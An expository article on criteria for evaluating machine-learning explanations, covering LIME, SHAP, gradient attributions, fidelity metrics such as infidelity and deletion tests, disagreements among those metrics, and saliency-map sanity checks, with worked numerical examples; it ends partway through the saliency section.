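# Consistency, fidelity and out-of-distribution robustness as criteria for explanations of machine learning models

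## Extrinsic and intrinsic explanations

In machine learning, an explanation is information that helps a person understand why a model produces the outputs it does. The model is a mathematical function, usually written f, which turns an input x (such as the fields of a loan application or the pixels of a photograph) into a prediction f(x). A training procedure adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a collection of examples, called the training data. When there are only a few parameters, a person can read them and see what the model does with its input. But a deep neural network passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic units and may have billions of parameters, and a person can learn almost nothing about a particular prediction by reading them. Such models are therefore called "black boxes", and explainable artificial intelligence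 (XAI) is the field that tries to make them understandable.

Most explanations concern single predictions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defines explaining a prediction as presenting text or images that show how the parts of an input relate to the model's prediction. In its first example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A list like this, with a number for each input feature, is called a feature attribution. Feature attributions can be useful in practice. For example, the paper describes a classifier trained to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of the posts outside its training data, but an explanation showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection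 to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the Atheism class.

### Plausibility and fidelity

The explanation in that example exposed a real fault only if the classifier relied on "Posting". An explanation that named more sensible words would have been more convincing but would have left the fault in place. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers on language-processing models conflated two qualities. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction.

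Either quality can occur without the other. Some systems add a text generator to a model and train the generator on explanations that people have written. The training rewards text that resembles those explanations, and the reward does not depend on what the model computed. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility more sharply. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people of the prediction, regardless of whether the prediction was correct or the explanation is faithful. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the danger, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but false explanation may be the worst outcome there, because legal consequences depend on it.

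Neither people's ratings of an explanation nor their performance when using it can establish whether the explanation is true. Anyone able to judge its truth would already have to understand the model, and would then not need the explanation. Performance can improve even when an explanation is false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlighted words need not have played any part in the model's decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can measure it only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts.

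### Three ways of explaining from outside

Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs only the model's outputs. To explain the prediction for a single input, LIME builds a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates f only in the neighbourhood of that input.

1. Rewrite the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise: the words of a text, or the patches of similar neighbouring pixels ("superpixels") in an image. Mark every part that is present with a 1.
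2. Make altered copies by switching some of the 1s to 0 at random. In a text this removes words, and in an image it greys out patches.
3. Run the model on every altered copy z and record its output f(z).
4. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a measure of distance from the original input x and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Copies close to the original then count for most.
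5. Fit a linear model g to the recorded outputs, using no more than K of the parts, so that the weighted error Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² is as small as possible. Here z′ is the list of 1s and 0s that describes the copy z.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. The limit K keeps it short enough to read but makes it somewhat less accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that a laptop took under three seconds to explain a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 decision trees from 5,000 altered copies, and about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network. They also acknowledged that if a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, no list of patches can show this, and that where f is strongly curved even close to x, there may be no faithful linear model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists as one of LIME's drawbacks that the local linear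 approximation can be very different from the network.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes its idea from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a team earns among its members, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) has a plain description of it: put the players in a random order, add them one at a time, and credit each with the change to be expected when that player joins. In SHAP the players are the features and the earnings are the model's output. Suppose a credit model gives an average score of 10 when it has no information, 30 when it has only the applicant's income, 20 when it has only the debts, and 60 when it has both. If income comes first it adds 20; if it comes after debts it adds 40. Its Shapley value is the average, 30. Debts add 10 or 30, so their value is 20. Together the two values make up exactly the 50 points between the average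 score and the actual one. For a set F of features, and writing v(S) for the output when only the features in the subset S are known, the general formula is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that leave out feature i, and the factor in front is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

A set of p features has 2^p subsets, so twenty features already give more than a million. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) points out that this makes calculating Shapley values exactly intractable when there are many features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and a method for estimating the values, Kernel SHAP. It fits a weighted linear regression much as LIME does, but with weights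 that make the coefficients Shapley values.

The credit example leaves undefined the model's output "when it has only the debts". Most models cannot run with a field left blank, so the absent feature needs a replacement, called the baseline. Lundberg and Lee define the output with features missing as the average prediction over cases that share the known values. Because this average is hard to compute, they approximate it by drawing the missing values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known values. The definition is called observational (or conditional), and the approximation is called interventional (or marginal).

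The two calculations agree when features are independent but can differ when features are correlated, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The interventional calculation gave body mass index no credit, while the observational one gave it some because it is correlated with features that the model uses. Chen and colleagues concluded that the choice depends on whether one wants to learn about the model or about the data. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, had argued for the interventional calculation alone, because a program's inputs cause its output and only this calculation shows what happens when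 one sets an input. If the aim is to explain the model, both papers support the interventional calculation. The popular shap software mainly estimates the interventional version, while another package, shapr, estimates the observational one.

Gradient attributions use derivatives instead of random sampling. The derivative of the output with respect to a feature measures how fast the output changes as that feature changes. The idea is that an input matters if a small change in it makes a large change in the output (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*). One backward pass through the network computes all these derivatives. The basic version of the method multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020, *Explainable Deep Learning*).

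Take f = 3·a + b² at the point a = 1, b = 4, where the output is 19. The derivatives are 3 and 8, and the attributions are therefore 3 and 32, which add up to far more than 19. The trouble is that the slope at b = 4 is steeper than it was on the way there. A refinement called integrated gradients starts from a baseline input x′ and averages the derivative along the straight line from x′ to x:

attribution(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

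With a baseline of zero, the attributions become 3 and 16, which add up to the correct total. Integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline, which the user chooses.

### Models that are their own explanation

A model might predict the monthly rent of a flat as 300 + 12·(floor area in square metres) − 40·(kilometres from the centre). For a flat of 50 square metres, two kilometres from the centre, it predicts 300 + 600 − 80 = 820. Each feature's term is both a step in the calculation and that feature's contribution, so explaining the prediction requires no surrogate or altered copies. A small decision tree is as easy to follow. It tests whether an applicant's income is above some figure, then perhaps whether they missed a payment in the past year. As *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) notes, the reader can trace the path of answers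 to the prediction without any additional tool.

Lundberg and Lee note that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, since it represents itself perfectly. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the aim of intrinsic interpretability as building models in which the explanation is inseparable from the computation. For most of its history, this approach was largely confined to simple models such as linear models and generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature.

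A model that is its own explanation can still be hard to understand, because an accurate explanation can be too long to be of much use. Ribeiro and colleagues observed that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a linear model's prediction, no user can be expected to understand why the model made it, even though every weight can be inspected.

### Two distinctions, and where gradients belong

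Many authors distinguish explanations made afterwards from self-explaining models. Madsen and colleagues contrast an "intrinsic" paradigm, which designs models to be explainable, with a "post-hoc" one, which explains models after training, though they note that no agreed definitions exist. Ras and colleagues likewise reserve "intrinsic methods" for networks built to give an explanation along with the output.

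La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, separates two questions that this usage merges. The first is whether the model contains components that make its results easier to explain or is an ordinary network that someone must explain after the fact. La Rosa calls networks with such components self-explainable and methods for ordinary networks post-hoc. Self-explainable designs include concept bottlenecks, which force the computation through a layer of variables with human-readable names, and networks that compare the input with stored examples. The second question is where the explanation comes from. Extrinsic methods generate it by external means, such as surrogate models, while intrinsic methods draw on the model's inner workings.

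The answers usually go together, but not always. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain attention weights, which set how much each position in a text draws on every other. A researcher can trace these weights through the layers after training. This method is intrinsic because it uses only components of the model, but transformers are not considered self-explainable. La Rosa therefore calls the method both post-hoc and intrinsic. By the same distinction, an explanation is intrinsic if it comes directly from the quantities the model uses to compute its prediction, and extrinsic if it comes from something added outside the model. LIME and SHAP give extrinsic explanations, while the coefficients of the rent model are an intrinsic one.

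Gradients are harder to classify. La Rosa lists them with surrogate models as external means, but his wording leaves room for an objection. The backward pass runs through the network's actual weights and activations, so gradients might seem to draw on the inner workings as much as attention weights do. Computing them requires no imitation model and no guesses about neighbouring inputs. The objection is stronger for networks made of piecewise linear units, as many are. Close to a given input, such a network is a linear function (except at the boundaries between linear pieces), and the derivatives are its coefficients.

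Still, La Rosa's verdict seems right. The network makes its prediction by running forwards, from input to output, without computing or using the derivative of the output with respect to the input. That derivative also depends only on the function f, not on the steps by which a network computes it. Two networks with different internals but identical outputs on every input have identical gradients, and one could estimate those gradients without looking inside either network, by changing the inputs slightly and measuring the outputs. Attention weights cannot be recovered this way. In the rent model, the derivative with respect to floor area is 12, which is also the number by which the model multiplies the floor area, so the gradient coincides with an intrinsic explanation, but this is not generally true of deep networks.

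### A model with two inputs

A very small case will make the criteria easier to apply. Let the model be f(x) = 4·x1. It receives two inputs, x1 and x2, and uses only x1. In the training data x1 always equals x2, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that every training example is either (0, 0) or (1, 1). Three people offer explanations of how the model arrives at its output:

- A: the output is 4·x1.
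- B: the output is 4·x2.
- C: the output is 2·x1 + 2·x2.

The set-up, without the factor of 4, comes from Janzing and colleagues, who used it in their argument about how SHAP should fill in an absent feature.

Critics judge extrinsic explanations by three criteria. Fidelity is how correctly an explanation describes the model. Consistency is agreement between explanations that should agree, whether they come from repeated runs of one method, similar inputs, different methods or equally good models. Out-of-distribution robustness means that an explanation remains true of the model on inputs unlike the training data. In the small example, these are inputs where x1 and x2 differ.

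The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, collected the mathematical definitions of such properties and found that what one paper calls robustness another calls stability, or even fidelity. Their own "robustness" measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, which is consistency across similar inputs, not robustness to inputs far from the training data. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) uses "explanatory robustness" to mean that different methods produce the same explanation, which is also a kind of consistency. Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" for an axiom that compares two models. If a feature contributes at least as much in the first model as in the second, whatever the remaining features are, its attribution must not be smaller in the first.

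Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if its explanations differ between two such inputs, so measuring consistency provides evidence about fidelity. They did not endorse the assumption, which would fail if a model reached the same answer on similar inputs through different reasoning.

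## Fidelity and its measures

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches a model's outputs over a set of inputs. A surrogate g used to explain a model f has perfect fidelity if g(x) = f(x) for every input x in the set, and its fidelity falls as the differences between their outputs grow. Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity may compute its outputs very differently from the model. It also reproduces the model's errors, so if the model is wrong about a patient or borrower, the surrogate is wrong too.

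### Matching outputs and matching steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two ways an explanation can match a model. It has behavioural fidelity (they write "faithfulness") if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatory fidelity if its steps match the steps inside the model. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow, so an explanation that produces the model's outputs by different steps fails for that purpose. They define an explanation, written as an algorithm, as explanatorily faithful to a model over a data distribution to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the model's activations at that layer on inputs from that distribution.

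The model f(x) = 4·x1 illustrates the difference once we specify its internals. Suppose a network computes two hidden units, h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2, and then outputs 2·h1 + 2·h2. The x2 terms cancel, so Explanation A (the output is 4·x1) has perfect behavioural fidelity on every input. It is wrong as an account of the steps, because the network uses x2 in both hidden units before cancelling it in the output.

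The definition's clause about the distribution of data also matters. In the training data x1 always equals x2, so h2 is always 0. Someone who studied the network only on those data could report that it adds the two inputs and doubles the sum, and that the second unit does nothing. This is explanation C, 2·x1 + 2·x2, with a mechanism added. It satisfies the definition on the training data, since both hidden values and the output match. But at (1, 0) it gives 2 and the network gives 4, so an explanation of a model's internals can still fail on inputs unlike those used to develop it.

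*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) adopts both notions but objects to using layers as the unit of comparison. Engineers can flatten several layers into one or spread one over several, and researchers have found circuits that run across layers, so layer boundaries need not coincide with meaningful steps. The paper instead divides the model into components and requires each component's explanation to be detailed enough to rebuild it. If c is a component and c* is the version rebuilt from its explanation, the condition is d(c, c*) ≤ ε, where d measures how much two functions differ and ε is a tolerance that the user sets. This rules out empty explanations such as "a mathematical function", which is true of any component but too vague to rebuild one from.

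If every component matches exactly, the outputs of the whole must match too, so the condition includes behavioural fidelity. With a tolerance above zero the guarantee is weaker, because small errors in early components can grow as they pass through later ones. The choice of d also determines which inputs count. Gauderis and colleagues note that a comparison over naturally occurring inputs tests only whether the explanation fits what one observes, while a comparison over altered inputs tests whether it gets the causes right. For example, the explanation "the second unit is always 0" passes on the training data but fails when x1 and x2 are set to different values.

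### Truth about the model and truth about the world

Suppose x1 is 1 when a chest X-ray has a certain marker near its edge, x2 is 1 when the lung shows a cloudy patch, and the output is a score for infection. If all the infected patients in the training data came from a hospital that uses the marker, and nobody else did, x1 and x2 will agree throughout the training data. Explanation B attributes the score to the cloudy patch, which a radiologist would prefer, but it is false of the model. Explanation A is medically useless, but it correctly attributes the score to the marker, so anyone deciding whether to use the model needs it.

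*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses a 2021 experiment in which DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images. Heatmaps of the important regions highlighted, among other things, the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. DeGrave and colleagues then checked the heatmaps by intervention. When they swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the output changed much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and traces of the source predicted the label. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The heatmaps were faithful, but they displayed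 the marker in the same way as the lungs, and only someone who knew how the images had been gathered and what radiologists look for could tell which was spurious.

Oh and Jin conclude that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it are not enough to support a claim about how a disease works. Checking reliability means comparing the model's predictions with outcomes, and checking fidelity means comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check examines the structure of the disease, so even perfect results on both would not show that the model works as the disease does, which the claim also requires. Their hardest practical case is a confound that holds in every population available for testing. Suppose the way patients lie for an X-ray correlates with the diagnosis everywhere. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on pathology will then make identical predictions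 on all the data, so validation cannot distinguish them. Testing a sick patient who lies as healthy patients do would distinguish them, but someone has to create that case deliberately, which requires prior knowledge of the disease. Even a model that agreed with the phenomenon on every possible input could compute its answers through a different structure.

Oh and Jin grant that engineers can build causal knowledge into a model's architecture, so that a faithful explanation of the model also describes the world, but they argue that this knowledge came from the engineers and not from the explanation. They add that even where the architecture fixes the steps, it does not determine how the model carries out each one. Their argument seems sound, but it applies to science, where people explain models to learn about proteins or brains. A loan applicant who asks why a bank's model turned her down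 is asking about the model, so a faithful explanation is the right answer even if the model is bad.

Comparing an explanation with what experts consider important therefore does not measure its fidelity. If the model relies on the marker, the true explanation will score badly. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, objects to scoring against human-annotated rationales because nothing guarantees that the model's reasons are the same as the annotators'. Even so, tests against annotated or synthetic datasets were the most common kind in the review, with 119 publications proposing one. A safer way to obtain a known right answer, proposed by 12 publications, is to run the explanation method on a transparent model, whose workings anyone can read. This tests the method only on transparent models, so one must still assume that it does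 as well on opaque ones.

### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

For a surrogate, the natural measure of behavioural fidelity is agreement with the model. If the model sorts inputs into classes, one can report the share of inputs to which both assign the same class. If it outputs a number, one can report the average squared gap, giving more weight to inputs z that are close to the input x under explanation:

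error(g) = Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² / Σ π(z).

LIME minimises this quantity, without the division by the total weight, when it fits its surrogate. This makes the measure awkward to use as an independent test of LIME. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that surrogate methods often have a metric built into their construction, and that a metric may stop being a reliable check once a method optimises for it.

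The choice of weights π can determine whether an explanation counts as faithful. For example, the tangent line g(x) = 6x − 9 can serve as an explanation of f(x) = x² at x = 3. The two functions differ by 0.01 at x = 3.1 and by 4 at x = 5. If the point at 5 gets a hundredth of the weight of the point at 3.1, the weighted mean squared error over these two points is about 0.16. If they get equal weight, it is about 8. Both figures are correct, but a reader needs to know the weights to interpret them. The share of matching classes can mislead when one class is much more common than the others. If a lender's model approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody agrees with it 95% of the time but explains none of the refusals.

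In the two-input example, agreement on the training data cannot distinguish explanations A, B and C. The model and all three explanations output 0 at (0, 0) and 4 at (1, 1), so each explanation has zero error, and more data of the same kind would not change that. Distinguishing them requires intervening on the inputs. When x1 is set to 1 and x2 to 0, the model still outputs 4, as A implies, while B gives 0 and C gives 2.

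### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, built interventions of this sort into a measure for feature attributions. An attribution implies how much the output should change when particular features change. Their measure, infidelity, is the expected squared gap between the implied change and the observed one:

infidelity(φ) = E[ ( I·φ − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² ].

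Here φ is the list of attributions, one per feature, and I is a random change subtracted from the input. The product I·φ multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and sums the results, which gives the change in output that the attributions imply. The term in square brackets is the observed change in the model's output. A perfect score is zero.

For the input (1, 1), we remove either x1 or x2, each with probability one half, by setting it to 0. Removing x1 lowers the model's output from 4 to 0, while removing x2 doesn't change the output.

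| Explanation | Attributions to x1 and x2 | Implied change when x1 goes (observed: 4) | Implied change when x2 goes (observed: 0) | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0 | 4 | 0 | (0 + 0)/2 = 0 |
| B | 0, 4 | 0 | 4 | (16 + 16)/2 = 16 |
| C | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | (4 + 4)/2 = 4 |

Infidelity thus separates three explanations that the training data could not separate, and it ranks C, which gives half the credit to the right input, between the other two. It can do this because removing one feature creates the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur in training. Removal tests in general give a model unusual inputs, which causes problems of its own. Infidelity also depends on the scale of the output. For the model f(x) = x1, the corresponding explanations would score 0, 1 and 0.25, so infidelity is useful for comparing explanations of the same prediction but of little use for comparing explanations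 of different models. An older measure, the correlation between implied and observed changes over many groups of features, does not depend on scale, but for that reason it cannot detect when all the attributions are twice as large as they should be.

Infidelity scores depend on which changes I one allows. If we remove both features at once, the output falls by 4, each of the three explanations implies a fall of 4, and all of them score 0. Yeh and colleagues proved which explanations are best for several choices of I. If the only change is a jump to a fixed baseline, the best explanations are those whose parts add up to the total change in output, which include integrated gradients. If the change is a vanishingly small step in one feature, the gradient is best. Setting single features to zero favours occlusion, a method that credits each feature with the drop its removal causes, and removing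 groups of features at random, with suitable weights, favours Shapley values. Several established methods are therefore each optimal under some version of infidelity, so a good score is impressive only if one had a reason beforehand for choosing that version. Yeh and colleagues give such a reason for images. They delete square patches because deleting scattered pixels removes little information, as the neighbouring pixels still show what was there.

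### Deletion, insertion and selected features

Many people use an attribution only for its ranking: which features mattered most? Deletion tests check the ranking by removing features in order, from the highest-ranked down, and recording how fast the model's score for its original prediction falls. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write the best-known version, the area over the perturbation curve, as

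AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σ E[ s(x) − s(x_k) ], with k running from 0 to L,

where s is the score and x_k is the input after the k highest-ranked features have gone. Samek and colleagues, who introduced the measure for images in 2017, used squares of 9 by 9 pixels as features and filled the removed ones with random values. At the input (1, 1), explanation A puts x1 first. The drops are 0, 4 and 4, and the average is 2.67. Explanation B removes x2 first, giving drops of 0, 0 and 4 and an average of 1.33. Explanation C ranks the two inputs equally, so its result depends on how one breaks the tie. An insertion test runs the other way. It starts from an emptied input, such as a blurred photograph, restores the features in order of rank and rewards a ranking that brings the score back quickly. Neither test takes any notice of the sizes of the attributions except as they affect the order.

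Some explanations consist of nothing but a selection, for example the words in a review that led to its classification as negative. DeYoung and colleagues (2020), who assembled a benchmark for language models that give such selections, defined two measures. Write R for the selected words, x^R for the text with only those words left, and x∖R for the text without them. Then

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x^R), comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x∖R).

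Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when it sees only the selected words, so, confusingly, a good selection has low sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those words are removed, which should be high. Suppose a model gives a hotel review a 0.9 probability of being negative, 0.85 if it sees only the selected words and 0.3 if it sees only the rest. Sufficiency is then 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

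Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can differ sharply when words interact. Suppose the review contains both "filthy" and "disgusting", and either word alone makes the model certain. Selecting "filthy" gives perfect sufficiency but no comprehensiveness, because "disgusting" remains after "filthy" is removed. Dembinsky and colleagues mention this problem with redundant features as a general weakness of removal tests. Suppose instead that the model responds to "not" and "good" only when both are present. Deleting "not" makes the score collapse, but "not" alone has no effect, so selecting only "not" gives high comprehensiveness and poor sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues also averaged both measures over selections of different lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, which makes the result depend less on the length chosen.

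### Whether the explanation carries over to other inputs

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, approached fidelity without removing anything. If a picture's classification as savannah has the explanation "contains a zebra", then other pictures with zebras ought to come out as savannah as well. They turned this into two measures for classifiers. Write e(x) for the explanation of the prediction for x, and draw a second input x′ at random from the inputs that arise in use:

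consistency(x) = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) ],

sufficiency(x) = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) is true of x′ ].

Both quantities measure fidelity, but their names are unfortunate. Consistency here measures whether inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction, not whether explanations agree with one another. Sufficiency here differs from DeYoung and colleagues' measure of the same name.

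An invented example illustrates the difference between consistency and sufficiency. In a collection of pictures, 40 have the explanation "contains a zebra", and the model labels 38 of them savannah and 2 city. For one of the savannah pictures, consistency is 38/40, or 0.95. Another 10 pictures also contain a zebra but have different explanations, such as "contains a baobab tree" or "contains a fence", and the model labels half of them savannah. Sufficiency counts these too, so it is 43/50, or 0.86. The two measures are equal for a decision tree fitted to a model's outputs, because the path to a leaf is true of exactly the inputs that reach that leaf. Both equal the probability that the model gives the same label to two random inputs from the same leaf, averaged over the leaves and weighted by the number of inputs in each.

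Consistency in this sense means that a reader could recover the prediction from the explanation alone. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that SHAP has perfect consistency, because SHAP values add up to the output minus a constant, so identical values imply identical outputs. LIME does not have it, and neither do gradients unless one supplies the missing constant. But perfect consistency is a weak guarantee, since a method that always assigned the model's whole output to x2 would also have it, even though the model ignores x2.

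Both definitions depend on the distribution of inputs, so an explanation's score can change even when the explanation and the model stay the same. In the two-input example, A and B can be written as rules for the prediction at (1, 1): "because x1 = 1" and "because x2 = 1". On the training data each has a sufficiency of 1, because every input to which either rule applies gets the output 4. If the model is then used where all four combinations of inputs are equally common, the first rule still scores 1. The second now applies to both (1, 1), with output 4, and (0, 1), with output 0, so its sufficiency drops to one half. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which might be reasonable in North America but not in Australia, and conclude that users may need to reassess faithfulness in each new setting.

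### The range of measures in use

These families are only some of the existing metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2025, found 362 publications that introduced a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups by how they work. They then asked which of seven qualities each group measures. Many more groups measure fidelity than any other quality, 18 of them directly and 3 in part. Dembinsky and colleagues treat fidelity as the foundation of the other qualities, since an explanation that need not be correct could be anything. Their notion of fidelity covers both correctness and completeness, so a heatmap fails if it leaves out an important region or includes an irrelevant one. They distinguish fidelity from accuracy, which is how well a prediction matches the true answer.

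Of the publications that propose fidelity metrics, 75 remove or alter features in the order given by an explanation, 34 compare a surrogate's outputs with the model's, and only 3 check an explanation against the model's internal workings. These counts don't measure how often people use each metric, but the imbalance is too large to be an accident of counting. Researchers have dozens of ways to test behavioural fidelity and hardly any to test explanatory fidelity. A further 10 publications propose retraining the model for evaluation, for instance after removing the features that an explanation ranks highest. Retraining changes the model being explained, and Dembinsky and colleagues warn that it can do so in uncontrolled ways. They found no generally accepted way to quantify fidelity, and few metrics with a threshold for what counts as good.

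### Criteria that contradict one another

The variety of measures matters more because they can disagree, as Shanklin and colleagues proved with a counterexample. Their model has four features, each present or absent, and its score is 20 when all are present. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three attributions, and for sufficiency and comprehensiveness they select each attribution's two highest-ranked features.

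| Attributions to features 1 to 4 | Selection | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each measure, and any two of the measures rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. The first attribution reproduces the four single-feature drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1 out of 20, so they are a poor selection by the sufficiency test. Removing only feature 3 or only feature 4 lowers the score by 2 or 1 respectively, but removing both lowers it by 19, because each largely makes up for the absence of the other. A test that removes single features cannot detect this interaction, which is also why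 sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree here. If the score were a plain sum of one term per feature, the two measures would always add up to the same total, and a selection that did better on one would do better on the other.

A single constructed model proves only that contradictions are possible, but there is some evidence that they are common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, reports that Tomsett and colleagues found several popular faithfulness metrics to be only weakly correlated, with the method ranked highest by one metric often ranked lowest by another. They also found that some metrics depend heavily on settings that their inventors had not documented. The taxonomy recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. Reporting disagreement is honest, but it does not help an auditor decide whether an explanation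 is good enough.

Shanklin and colleagues propose stating the choice of measure explicitly and justifying it by how the explanation will be used. They show that each of eight common criteria is an average or correlation over comparisons, and that each results from three decisions: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that the criteria are neither rival concepts of fidelity nor noisy measurements of a single quantity. An attribution or a selection of words leaves unclear what is being claimed about the model. For example, "these two words mattered" might mean that the prediction needs them or that they are enough for it, and different measures fit the two readings.

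This diagnosis explains the table well. The claim that there is one shared concept is less secure, because the common form admits only criteria that depend on the model's scores for the original and altered inputs. It excludes criteria based on the model's internal steps, which might express a rival concept. None of the eight could distinguish the network whose two hidden units cancel x2 from one that only multiplies x1 by 4.

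Shanklin and colleagues take as their test case the notice that an American lender must send when it refuses credit. The law requires the notice to state the principal reasons for the refusal, and the official interpretation requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for models too complex to read. It compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant, uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose of the notice can settle the choice of reference applicant. Applicants should learn where they fell short of approval, so the reference should be someone near the pass mark. The procedure permits this, but the Wells Fargo researchers illustrated it with a favourable profile, at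 the 75th percentile on every factor.

Factors that act together are harder to rank. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice, and the applicant would have no reason to check the record of credit use for mistakes. Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would change the score solves this problem, but it fails when either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty. If an applicant has both, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave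 the choice of ranking open, and ask whoever adopts one to explain why it suits the notice.

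## How faithful extrinsic explanations have proved

It can be easy to show that an explanation is unfaithful, even though it is hard to show that one is faithful enough for a credit notice. If an explanation describes a model, a very different model should receive a different explanation. In 2018, some widely used methods for explaining image classifiers were found to fail even this test.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

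In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined methods that produce saliency maps, which are feature attributions drawn as heatmaps over an image. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working down in 17 stages until no learned weights remained. At each stage they made new maps for the same photographs and compared them with the original maps. They ran the same test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

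The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed as the weights changed. GradCAM uses gradients at one of the network's last layers to mark the regions that count towards a class. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient variant that sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map throughout, even when all the weights were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together, failed in the same way.

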